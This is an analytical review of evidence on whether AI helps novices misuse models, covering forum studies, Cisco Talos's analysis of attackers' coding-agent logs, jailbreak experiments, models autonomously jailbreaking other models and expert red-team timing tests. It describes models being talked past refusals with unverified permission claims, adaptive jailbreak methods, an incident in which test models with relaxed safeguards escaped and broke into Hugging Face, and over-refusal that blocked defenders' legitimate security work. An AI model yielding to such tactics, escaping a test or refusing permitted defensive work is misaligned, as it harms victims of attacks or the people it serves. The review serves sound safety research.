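AI-assisted bypassing, in which a non-expert asks a model to devise the bypass, was less developed. The jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues quote are methods that people passed on to one another, and none clearly shows a beginner getting a model to invent one. If models became good at this, beginners could stop being held back by jailbreaks that expire.

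### Why safeguards might deter newcomers

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make AI meaningfully harder for newcomers to misuse, even though determined people can get round them. They admit this is surprising for a paper otherwise critical of the AI industry. They argue that many high-volume schemes make very little from each victim or web page, so criminals need a method that works cheaply thousands of times. A jailbreak that fails after a few days may take more effort than it saves.

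They compare this with police action against booters, services that rent out denial-of-service attacks. Earlier research found that repeated closures made the business more costly and harder to expand, even though new booters tend to replace the ones that police close. Safeguards could have a similar effect if AI companies keep fixing jailbreaks, even when people keep finding new ones.

The market in paid bypasses also suggests that safeguards hinder non-experts. Hughes and colleagues quote an advertisement for sexualised images of real women, made without their consent, at a dollar each, and reason that the service would attract few customers if anyone could easily get the same images from a mainstream model. In early 2026 Grok produced such images with few restrictions, and so many people made them that there were calls to ban X, the social network that offers Grok. The contrast suggests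 that safeguards on other models had been stopping many people who lacked the skill or patience to get round them.

It is less certain that most buyers of bypasses were unable to make their own. The advertisement dates from spring 2023, well before jailbreaks became scarce, so it can't show the effect of later safeguards. The sellers also said they had built the AI themselves, so their customers may have been paying for a specialised tool or for computing power, with no mainstream safeguard involved. At a dollar an image, even a capable person might pay to save time, just as a programmer might have rented Blackhole. The advertisement also doesn't show how many people bought anything.

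The market shows that some people would rather pay for a bypass than make one themselves, many of them probably because they lack the skill. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of these services as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. It would also help to know what buyers had tried before they paid.

### Successes that forum posts could miss

People who have found a profitable use for AI may not tell their competitors about it. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that a major advance would still become known because people would start selling tools or guides. Their argument is reasonable, since exploit kits and booters both soon had many sellers. It is less convincing for recent developments, because a market takes time to form and may form on Telegram or Discord rather than on forums.

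A fall in the number of threads on a topic is also hard to interpret on its own. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because people had found methods that worked. Discussion of Dark AI declined too, but they connect that decline with disappointment. Members shared successful methods for writing articles but gave Dark AI poor reviews, which supports the distinction.

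Beginners may be especially hard to observe on forums. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. About 9% of the users wrote 48% of the posts and comments. The rest typically wrote two posts or comments and were active for less than a day. If a beginner asks one question and then succeeds with a chatbot, the forum may have no record of it.

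Sundriyal and colleagues otherwise largely support the Cambridge findings. AI terms appeared in only 0.30% of some 373,000 posts and comments, and names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT accounted for 109 matches. The hacking community produced 62% of the AI discussion, while the communities focused on attacking banks and laundering money produced eight posts or comments about AI between them. Sundriyal and colleagues found no evidence that AI had transformed these later steps of fraud, but they cannot tell whether AI had reached a limit, was spreading slowly or was in use by people who did not discuss it.

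The Cambridge data comes from forums that anyone can join, which leaves out more selective groups. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) partly fills this gap with data from a security company whose collection includes invitation-only communities. It covers 163 conversations on 21 forums from January to July 2025. Members were increasingly curious about AI but doubted its effectiveness and worried about getting caught. They mostly tried to adapt or jailbreak mainstream tools and had very little success with custom-made criminal ones. The agreement with the Cambridge findings is encouraging, although this study also relies on what criminals chose to write.

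Most of this evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer mistakes that a beginner would have to correct. In July 2026 Axios reported that a single hacker had used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that investigated it, thought someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. But Walton noted that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address in the ransom demand, and that the attack had not encrypted the victim's data in a recoverable way. A beginner might not have noticed either mistake.

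Reports of individual attacks can also make them seem more common than they are. Dupont and colleagues give the example of a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claiming that AI was involved in 80% of ransomware attacks, which security professionals quickly debunked. Attackers' prompts are more direct evidence than forum posts or such estimates. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied some of these prompts and reached a contrary conclusion about low-skilled attackers.

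## Prompt logs left behind by attackers

AI coding assistants keep records of their sessions on the computers where people use them. These prompt logs contain the user's requests and often what the model did in reply. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, part of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of logs that attackers had left behind. It found that safeguards gave little protection and that an attacker's existing skill largely determined how much the AI helped.

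Attackers wrote the prompts in these logs to get work done, whereas forum posts can be boasts, complaints or entertainment. The logs also record refusals and repeated requests that people might never mention in public. Their main weakness is that nobody knows how typical they are.

### What the researchers recovered

The logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, tools that can write code, edit files and run commands. Nick Biasini, a senior member of the research group, said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. Some attackers appeared to be using companies' AI accounts without permission instead of paying for their own.

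Cisco Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't give the number of logs, attackers or requests. It describes about ten cases, picked to show the breadth of what it found. The evidence varies by case. The researchers recovered the attacker's instruction files and results, but no conversation, from an operation that stole passwords and access keys from websites. They had conversations from another operation, which mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, but none that connected the AI directly to the mining tools. In several cases they could not tell whether the user was a criminal or a legitimate security tester.

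Researchers therefore can't calculate a success rate. Cisco Talos writes that most actors got the models to comply, but this could mean most of a dozen people or most of several hundred. Failed attempts are probably missing from the logs too, because someone who gives up after the first refusal builds nothing and is less likely to run a server that researchers might later find open.

### Refusals that came late or did not last

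Cisco Talos found that attackers got past the safeguards across several models and platforms without any sophisticated technique. An unverified claim that they had permission was often enough.

Some refusals held. One model refused to run an exploit against a working website without written authorisation, and refused to help the same user with a fake form for collecting passwords. Models often asked an inexperienced bug hunter for proof of permission, and one would confirm certain weaknesses but not change anything on the target's systems. But the same users got help with similar work in other conversations. Another attacker argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to an uncensored one.

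The conclusion that safeguards "accomplished little" therefore applies to whole projects. Individual requests failed, sometimes repeatedly, but a refusal seldom ended the project in the cases Cisco Talos describes.

### Two attackers who could not program well

One attacker who knew little about programming wanted to carry out denial-of-service attacks. The model asked some questions about the intended target and then built the basic tool. The attacker's questions showed that they did not know how it worked. When machines failed to connect to the tool, the attacker could only describe the problem and ask the model to fix it.

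The model began to object as the operator asked for more changes and the number of connected machines became apparent. It kept objecting through a long series of requests, but by then the operator already had a working tool. The operator still needed the model's help to repair or improve it, and getting that help took constant effort. Cisco Talos thought the operator might be able to make money from attacks if they could persuade the model to continue, but reports no completed attack and no income.

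The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already. Taking over so many devices may well have been harder than writing the tool, and the analysis does not cover how the operator did it or whether AI helped. Ten years earlier, someone with money and no technical knowledge could have rented a similar attack from a booter. The model clearly helped this person build something they could not have built alone, but it is much less clear whether it let them do more harm than a rented service would have.

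The other attacker was an experienced bulk mailer but a weak programmer. Their project sent messages to old email addresses, many apparently belonging to other companies' customers, to find out which addresses still worked. The system could hold tens of millions of records. The model did most of the programming and ran the servers, sometimes on instructions as short as "u do it".

The model first objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It dropped the objection when the mailer said the addresses belonged to former users of their own website. It also suggested an innocent explanation for other companies' names in the data, although the mailer had elsewhere described those records as coming from separate outside audiences.

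The mailer ended up with a large system that worked badly. The digital signatures that help email providers recognise genuine senders failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the messages. The system queued far more mail than it could deliver, and its control panels crashed. In much of the recorded work, the model was fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. The mailer later planned a campaign to promote a mobile game, but the logs contain no confirmation that any of those messages went out.

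Both attackers depended on a model for programming, but the mailer knew what a working email operation should look like. When the system reported that all 2,050 messages in a batch had arrived, the mailer recognised this as implausible and told the model to investigate. The denial-of-service operator had much less of the knowledge needed to catch such a mistake. Knowing the subject well enough to notice errors may therefore matter as much as being able to write code, though the mailer's system was still unreliable.

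### How far skill explains the results

Other cases fit the same pattern. Cisco Talos says the attacker who stole passwords and access keys was better at running an intrusion than at writing software. The attacker had a list of 9,180 target computers and collected data from 54. A security tester with modest experience had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and the log records no successful login. By contrast, a toolkit called Hephaestus could carry out a whole intrusion without a human, and its operators compromised a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

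However, the researchers mostly judged the attackers' skill from the same files that recorded their results. Attackers whose tools worked will therefore look more skilled than those whose tools kept failing, even if luck or a better model made the difference. The finding would be stronger if the researchers had known how skilled each person was before the attacks.

A controlled experiment avoids part of this problem. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network, and one member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. Participants earned points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more points for serious ones.

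| | With AI | Without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 (one run) |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the benefit was not confined to a few exceptional testers. But the best result came from someone working without AI, and the AI working alone never got into the internal network, so human direction evidently still mattered.

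These results do not conflict with what Cisco Talos found about beginners, because the participants were not beginners at attacking networks. All 40 broke into the outer part of the network, including the 20 who had no AI. The experiment shows that AI can help people who already have this skill, but it provides little evidence about how much AI would help beginners.

### Why the Cambridge study reached a different conclusion

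In their forum study, Hughes and colleagues also found that beginners got little out of AI coding tools, which is consistent with the logs on skill. However, they concluded that safeguards make misuse meaningfully harder for newcomers, whereas Biasini's advice in Axios was "Don't trust model guardrails."

Part of the explanation may be that the attackers in the logs mostly wanted software. Much of what they asked for, such as help testing a website for weaknesses, was dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful purposes. Forum members also wanted help with programming, but some of their requests were openly harmful. Making sexual images of a real woman without her consent is always harmful, so a model can refuse the request whoever is asking. Safeguards could therefore work fairly well against openly harmful requests and poorly against dual-use ones.

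Claims of permission do not always help, though. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in an American competition. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers asked for help with the same tasks without those statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models seemed to treat a claim of permission as a sign of trickery.

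This finding is nearly the opposite of what the logs suggest, but both can be true. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 on single messages, while the attackers in the logs could argue with newer models over long sessions. Cisco Talos also did not count how often claims of permission failed. If nearly every attacker makes such a claim, it will appear in most successful cases even if it slightly reduces the chance of success.

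The two studies also observed different people. Many forum members were newcomers asking how to begin, while most of the attackers in the logs had already set up coding agents and had servers, target lists or stolen data. Even the denial-of-service operator, one of the least skilled attackers, seemed to control thousands of dollars' worth of other people's televisions. People who have invested this much are more likely to keep arguing with a model that refuses.

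Timing probably explains less of the difference. Most of the Cambridge data predates the rapid spread of AI coding tools in early 2026, and at least some of the logs postdate it. A model that builds and runs software over many hours has more opportunities to give harmful help than a chatbot that answers one question. But Hughes and colleagues saw safeguards still hindering forum members in 2026.

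The failed attempts missing from these logs could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with an attack, 90 give up when it refuses, and 10 persist until it agrees. If researchers find logs from only those 10, the safeguards will seem to have failed every time, even though they stopped 90 of the 100 people. Nobody knows the real proportion. Forum posts may instead understate how often safeguards fail, because people keep some jailbreaks secret.

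The sample of logs probably also leaves out some of the most capable attackers, since it came from people careless enough to expose their files. It may therefore understate what skilled people achieve with AI and overstate how easily an average beginner gets past a refusal.

Some cases in the logs support the Cambridge conclusion that safeguards cause friction. The clearest is the denial-of-service operator, who struggled for a long time to get a model to help. The logs are strong evidence that safeguards often fail to stop a persistent person with a dual-use request, but they provide little evidence of how many less persistent people the same safeguards discourage.

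### What stricter rules cost defenders

Companies could make models refuse more security work, but defenders need much of the same help as attackers. Defenders use it to examine malicious software, test their own systems and work out how an intruder got in. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do security work for a living.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. The system turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safeguards. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the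 commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused a large part of the work.

Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* says the refusals and the change of model delayed the response. Hugging Face does not say how long any delay lasted, and reports that AI still allowed it to do in hours what would usually take days. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But Hugging Face hosts AI models as a business, so it could change models more easily than most organisations, many of which would have had no replacement ready.

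Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* asked AI models to review computer logs and decide whether they were real or artificial. In early tests, safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts with Fable, even though the researchers used an account that Anthropic had approved for security professionals, with looser restrictions. They left Fable out of the main comparison, in which many other models completed the task. How much safeguards hinder defenders therefore depends heavily on the model they choose.

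How often a model refuses also depends on the task. The older models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 12.2% of the students' requests overall. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure, but none about analysing logs. Yu and colleagues chose the model for their experiment partly because its safeguards would not often interrupt authorised testing.

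Some attackers in Cisco Talos's own logs spent effort arguing with models. Its claim that refusals don't hinder attackers, because they can choose models that don't refuse, is therefore too strong. The claim is more accurate for skilled attackers, who can more easily find and run another model. Stricter rules might therefore hinder unskilled attackers most, but they would also hinder defenders who depend on the same commercial models.

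David Bianco of Cisco Talos writes in *Sorry, I can't help with that* that he wants security teams to set their own safeguards and does not oppose safeguards as such. Verifying users' credentials, as Wybitul proposes, would achieve little if safeguards still blocked verified users' ordinary work, as they did with Fable.

Verification also doesn't limit what a legitimate user does afterwards. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 participants with AI took actions against computers outside the area they had permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with AI took 505 such actions, most of them by four people, and the group without it took eight. Checking identities at the start would not have prevented this, because every participant had permission to attack part of the network.

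## Experiments with novices, and with models acting alone

Experiments can count failed attempts, which are missing from forum posts and prompt logs, because the researchers know how many people tried. But very few experiments have given non-experts a safeguard to get past and measured whether AI helped them. Some related experiments measure how much AI helps novices with difficult work, usually in biology. Others have one AI model attack another, with no novice involved.

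### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how well novices performed with access to AI models and with only the internet. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months and switched between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one coding task, in one condition.

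The tasks came from eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for participants with only the internet.

The study's summary says that the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

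odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

A 5% chance of a correct answer is odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, which is a probability of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or about 18%. This matches the reported 17%, allowing for rounding. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4 (17 ÷ 5), so the gain was large, but the summary overstates it.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and novices without it scored 5.1%. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, but they had more time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology test.

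AI made no significant difference on the longest virology task, where participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone a published paper describing the relevant method, and they suggest that it provided much of the help a model would otherwise have given. The human version of the task was mistakenly missing an instruction, which makes the result less certain. Still, it is an example of how uplift can shrink when people already have a good source of help.

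The novices also got less from the models than the models could provide. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. Someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the right answer or introduce errors into it.

### How often those novices mentioned safeguards

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safeguards had hardly hindered the participants. They write in their summary that 89.6% of those with AI "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. In the main text, they write only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim because it includes people who never mentioned the subject.

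After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The researchers suggested questions, including where participants had got stuck and when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none were about refusals or safeguards. An AI model then read the notes and marked 10.4% as describing a struggle with safeguards. The remaining 89.6% would include any participant who met a refusal, switched to another model and didn't think it worth mentioning.

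Their silence is still some evidence, since people who had struggled with refusals for hours would probably have said so when asked about frustrations. It is less clear how many people the figure represents. All the published percentages for this group fit a total of 77 (69 out of 77 is 89.6%), but the whole study had only 57 participants, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark.

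Many participants may also have had no safeguard to overcome, because some of the benchmarks cover ordinary laboratory biology, which is unlikely to trigger refusals. When the researchers gave the longest virology task to four models working alone, two of the models refused most or all of it. Safeguards could therefore block some of this work, but a participant could usually switch to another model.

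The participants also included expert red teamers and people with experience of testing models or writing prompts for them, who were not experts in biology but already had the skill that a jailbreak requires. The study is therefore good evidence that AI helped people answer biology questions, but much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary user could get past a model's safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

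People can learn to answer questions about laboratory work from a chatbot more easily than they can learn to do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks related to producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

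Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI succeeded at growing cells 1.25 times as often, but the odds ratio is about 1.8, so odds ratios need careful interpretation when success is common.

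The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit on the core tasks. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI tended to get further before they stopped.

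The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the study, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

The two studies are compatible, because a person can choose the right answer on a screen and still be unable to carry out the procedure by hand. However, the models that Hong and colleagues provided had their filters switched off, so the filters cannot explain the trial's disappointing result for AI. The trial measured uplift in laboratory work and provides no evidence about how well novices can get past filters.

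### Ordinary people who tried to get past a safeguard

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes an experiment that tests much more directly whether AI helps non-experts with jailbreaks. The researchers asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, with as many attempts as they liked. Half the participants rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below on a ten-point scale, and the researchers classed them as novices. Within each half, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help plan their attempts and 23 could not.

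The self-rated experts did better. Some novices failed every time, but others succeeded with their own ideas. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, which the researchers attributed to people being able to jailbreak GPT-3.5 without much help. They also thought that working with an AI assistant took more knowledge than many simpler approaches, which would limit its value to beginners.

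This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much AI helps people get past a safeguard, but it has serious limits. The statistical test combined novices and experts, so it did not isolate the effect on novices, and it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. ChatGPT also had its own safeguards and refused nine people who began by openly asking for help with the fake story. Both the target and the assistant were primitive by 2026 standards, and while a modern assistant might be far more useful, a modern target would also be harder to jailbreak.

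A contest at Penn State has attracted more optimistic claims about amateurs. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports that 52 contestants submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from AI models, and that 53 of the prompts gave similar results when researchers tried them on several models. The underlying paper is *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, by Guo, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. The contest took place in November 2023, according to the *Bias-a-thon* page of the Penn State Center for Socially Responsible AI.

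The contest showed that people without technical training can find faults in AI models. But contestants sent in only their successes, so nobody knows how often they failed. Getting a biased answer is also different from getting dangerous instructions, because the developer may never have noticed the bias, and then there was no safeguard to defeat.

In a more recent experiment, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*) asked members of the public to reword a short personal account until an automated lie detector changed its verdict. Each person had ten tries and saw the detector's confidence after each. About 52% succeeded, not counting people whose changes strayed too far from the original meaning.

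The researchers gave the same job to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. It made lies pass as the truth 90.6% of the time, but made true accounts look like lies only 4.2% of the time. AI help might therefore be very effective for one task and nearly useless for another that looks very similar. No participant worked with the model, so the experiment did not measure uplift. The target was also a research program that reported its own confidence, and an AI company would have no reason to make its filter do that.

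### Models that attack other models

If a model could carry out a whole jailbreak alone, a novice's lack of skill might hardly matter. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, could do this in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. Each one conversed with nine target models and tried to get harmful answers to 70 test requests. Three AI models, two of which were also targets, scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

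The researchers report an overall success rate of 97.14%. For 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target earned the top score. This does not mean that 97% of conversations ended in a jailbreak.

Results varied widely between targets. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to two of the 70 requests (2.86%), while DeepSeek-V3 gave one to 90%. GPT-4o, which the researchers describe as arguably the most widely adopted target, gave one to 61.43%. Results varied almost as much between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on 90% of requests and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%.

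To test whether reasoning mattered, the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. It obtained only four top-scoring answers out of 900. They concluded that reasoning was essential, but in their other results Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had an average score of 0.55, below the 0.885 that DeepSeek-V3 achieved on a smaller set of requests. Reasoning may help a great deal but not be enough on its own.

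The paper describes jailbreaking as now "accessible to non-experts", but no novice took part. The researchers wrote the attacking models' instructions themselves and improved them through extensive testing. An attacking model given only a brief order did not appear able to succeed. A novice would therefore have to write instructions of similar quality or get them from someone else, and a novice who copied them would be using a packaged tool that happened to run on an AI model.

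The researchers did not publish their instructions. They tested a simple defence, which was to attach a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received. With the reminder in place, their strongest attacker, DeepSeek-R1, obtained only five top-scoring answers out of 900. They did not test whether the reminder would make a model less useful to ordinary users.

### How small chances add up

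A high overall success rate can result from many attempts that each have a small chance of success. Suppose that each of 36 pairings has a 5% chance of succeeding with a particular request, and that the results are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^36 = 1 − 0.158 = 0.842

A 5% success rate for each pairing would therefore produce an overall rate of about 84%. An overall rate of 97.14% would require only about 9.4% per pairing.

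This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in the experiment. The real pairings had very different chances of success, and their outcomes were not independent, because a request that is easy for one attacker will often be easy for the others. Hagendorff and colleagues report that between 2.31% and 7.89% of individual answers earned the top score, depending on the subject. The share of conversations with at least one such answer would be higher, since each conversation contained up to ten answers.

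The overall rate is relevant to someone who can try many attackers and targets and needs only one useful answer, but a company that wants to know how well its own model resists attacks needs the rate for that model. The 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet counts a success by any of the four attackers, so the rate for a typical attacker may be lower.

Researchers often compare jailbreak success rates that count attempts differently. A method that gets many tries at each request can look better than one that gets a single try, even if it is no more effective. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and an old one by three-year survival. The new drug could look better just because its patients had less time to die.

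The standard for counting an attack as successful matters at least as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One kind of attack had a 96.0% success rate when a program searched the answers for certain keywords, but 2.7% when an AI model judged whether the answers were harmful. In another test, the researchers sent each request 100 times unchanged. Every request succeeded at least once by the keyword method, but only half did according to the AI judge.

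This matters especially for novices, who could eventually get a real answer by repeating a request but be unable to tell it from the bad ones.

### Tests on newer models

In May 2026, Cisco's AI Threat Research team published a comparison of 15 closed models (ones whose parameters the public cannot download) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives attack success rates of 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and 7.9% to 88.3% for longer conversations.

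| Model | Single message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Most of these models were much weaker in longer conversations, although Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was stronger. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in longer conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when its reasoning was switched on. A user might change such a setting for speed or cost without realising that it affects safety.

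Cisco's figures do not show how many people could obtain seriously dangerous help. Many of the failures in the single-message tests involved hate speech, profanity or specialised advice, and swearing is a much less serious failure than explaining how to make a weapon. The comparison did not measure what novices could do, and Cisco sells products that protect companies' AI systems.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports lower rates from a test in which three leading models attacked one another. The attackers succeeded in 108 of 945 attempts (11.43%). The targets had different weaknesses. In repeated tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to protect a secret in 30 of 60 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three. But when the attacker falsely claimed authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 attempts and Claude in none. A novice who fails against one model might therefore succeed against another with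 no more skill.

The largest of these tests used 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used another AI model as the attacker and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed the answer was harmful. On the two methods that all three models faced, 2.72% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three, so a later release was not necessarily safer, though Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference.

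Fixed tricks, which disguise every request in the same way, succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A novice who copies an old trick from a forum will therefore probably fail against models like these. This fits forum members' complaints that shared jailbreaks soon stop working. Methods in which the attacking model revised its approach after a refusal did much better, and usually succeeded within one or two revisions.

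Franco did not include the extra filters and monitoring that a company may run around its model, and these would lower the success rates for real users. On the other hand, an automated attacker can keep trying after repeated failures. Across all methods, Franco's attackers obtained 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, although most attempts failed.

For this test, Franco chose open-weight attacker models that had already been altered to remove their refusals, so that an attacker's refusals would not affect the results. An ordinary chatbot, however, might refuse to help a novice with the attack. DeepSeek-R1, one of the attackers that Hagendorff and colleagues used, sometimes withdrew from a conversation on safety or ethical grounds, but only after it recognised that it had achieved a jailbreak. The success of a novice who relies on AI may therefore depend on the safeguards of both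 the target model and the model helping with the attack.

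## How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

Automated tests measure how often attacks succeed, but not how much skilled work went into preparing them. The UK AI Security Institute measures that work more directly by timing how long its expert red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

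Non-experts do not take part in these tests, but the results indicate how much work a skilled person must do before non-experts have anything to copy.

### The latest tests

The institute's most recent results are for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

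The institute had needed about as long for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the team took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours, apparently for the same test.

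Testers have had less success with some other models. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 when it was released, according to The Decoder. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* includes a claim that the institute made "jailbreak progress" on it, but doesn't say how long that took, and the progress could fall well short of a universal jailbreak. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own testing did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company took measures against them.

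If testers spend 100 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak, one may still exist, but finding it would take them more than 100 hours. OpenAI does not say how many hours the four organisations spent on Astra, so their result is hard to compare with the institute's six hours for GPT-5.5.

### Why time is more informative than a yes or no

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A yes-or-no test would therefore not distinguish a system that failed in ten minutes from one that lasted a working day, but measuring the time experts need would. That measure also matches what developers are trying to achieve, since OpenAI accepts that any model is likely to have some universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

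OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because serious hacking with a model takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and a universal jailbreak saves the attacker from needing a new one for each. If each exchange needed its own ten-minute jailbreak, 50 exchanges would take more than eight hours. OpenAI says the attacker's effort would rise exponentially with the number of exchanges. That would be true if one failure forced the attacker to start again, but if they could retry just the failed exchange, the effort would rise only in proportion to the number of exchanges.

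Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, still considers time "a pretty rough metric". In a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said the team was working on better metrics. The time needed depends on who is testing and what they already know, and a lucky idea can save hours.

The time needed also depends on the testers' access. For GPT-5.6, testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and see immediately how the filters classified each message. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI also gave them versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and switched off certain protections so they could test the others separately. An outsider with the same skill would have none of this access and could lose their account partway through, so they would probably need longer.

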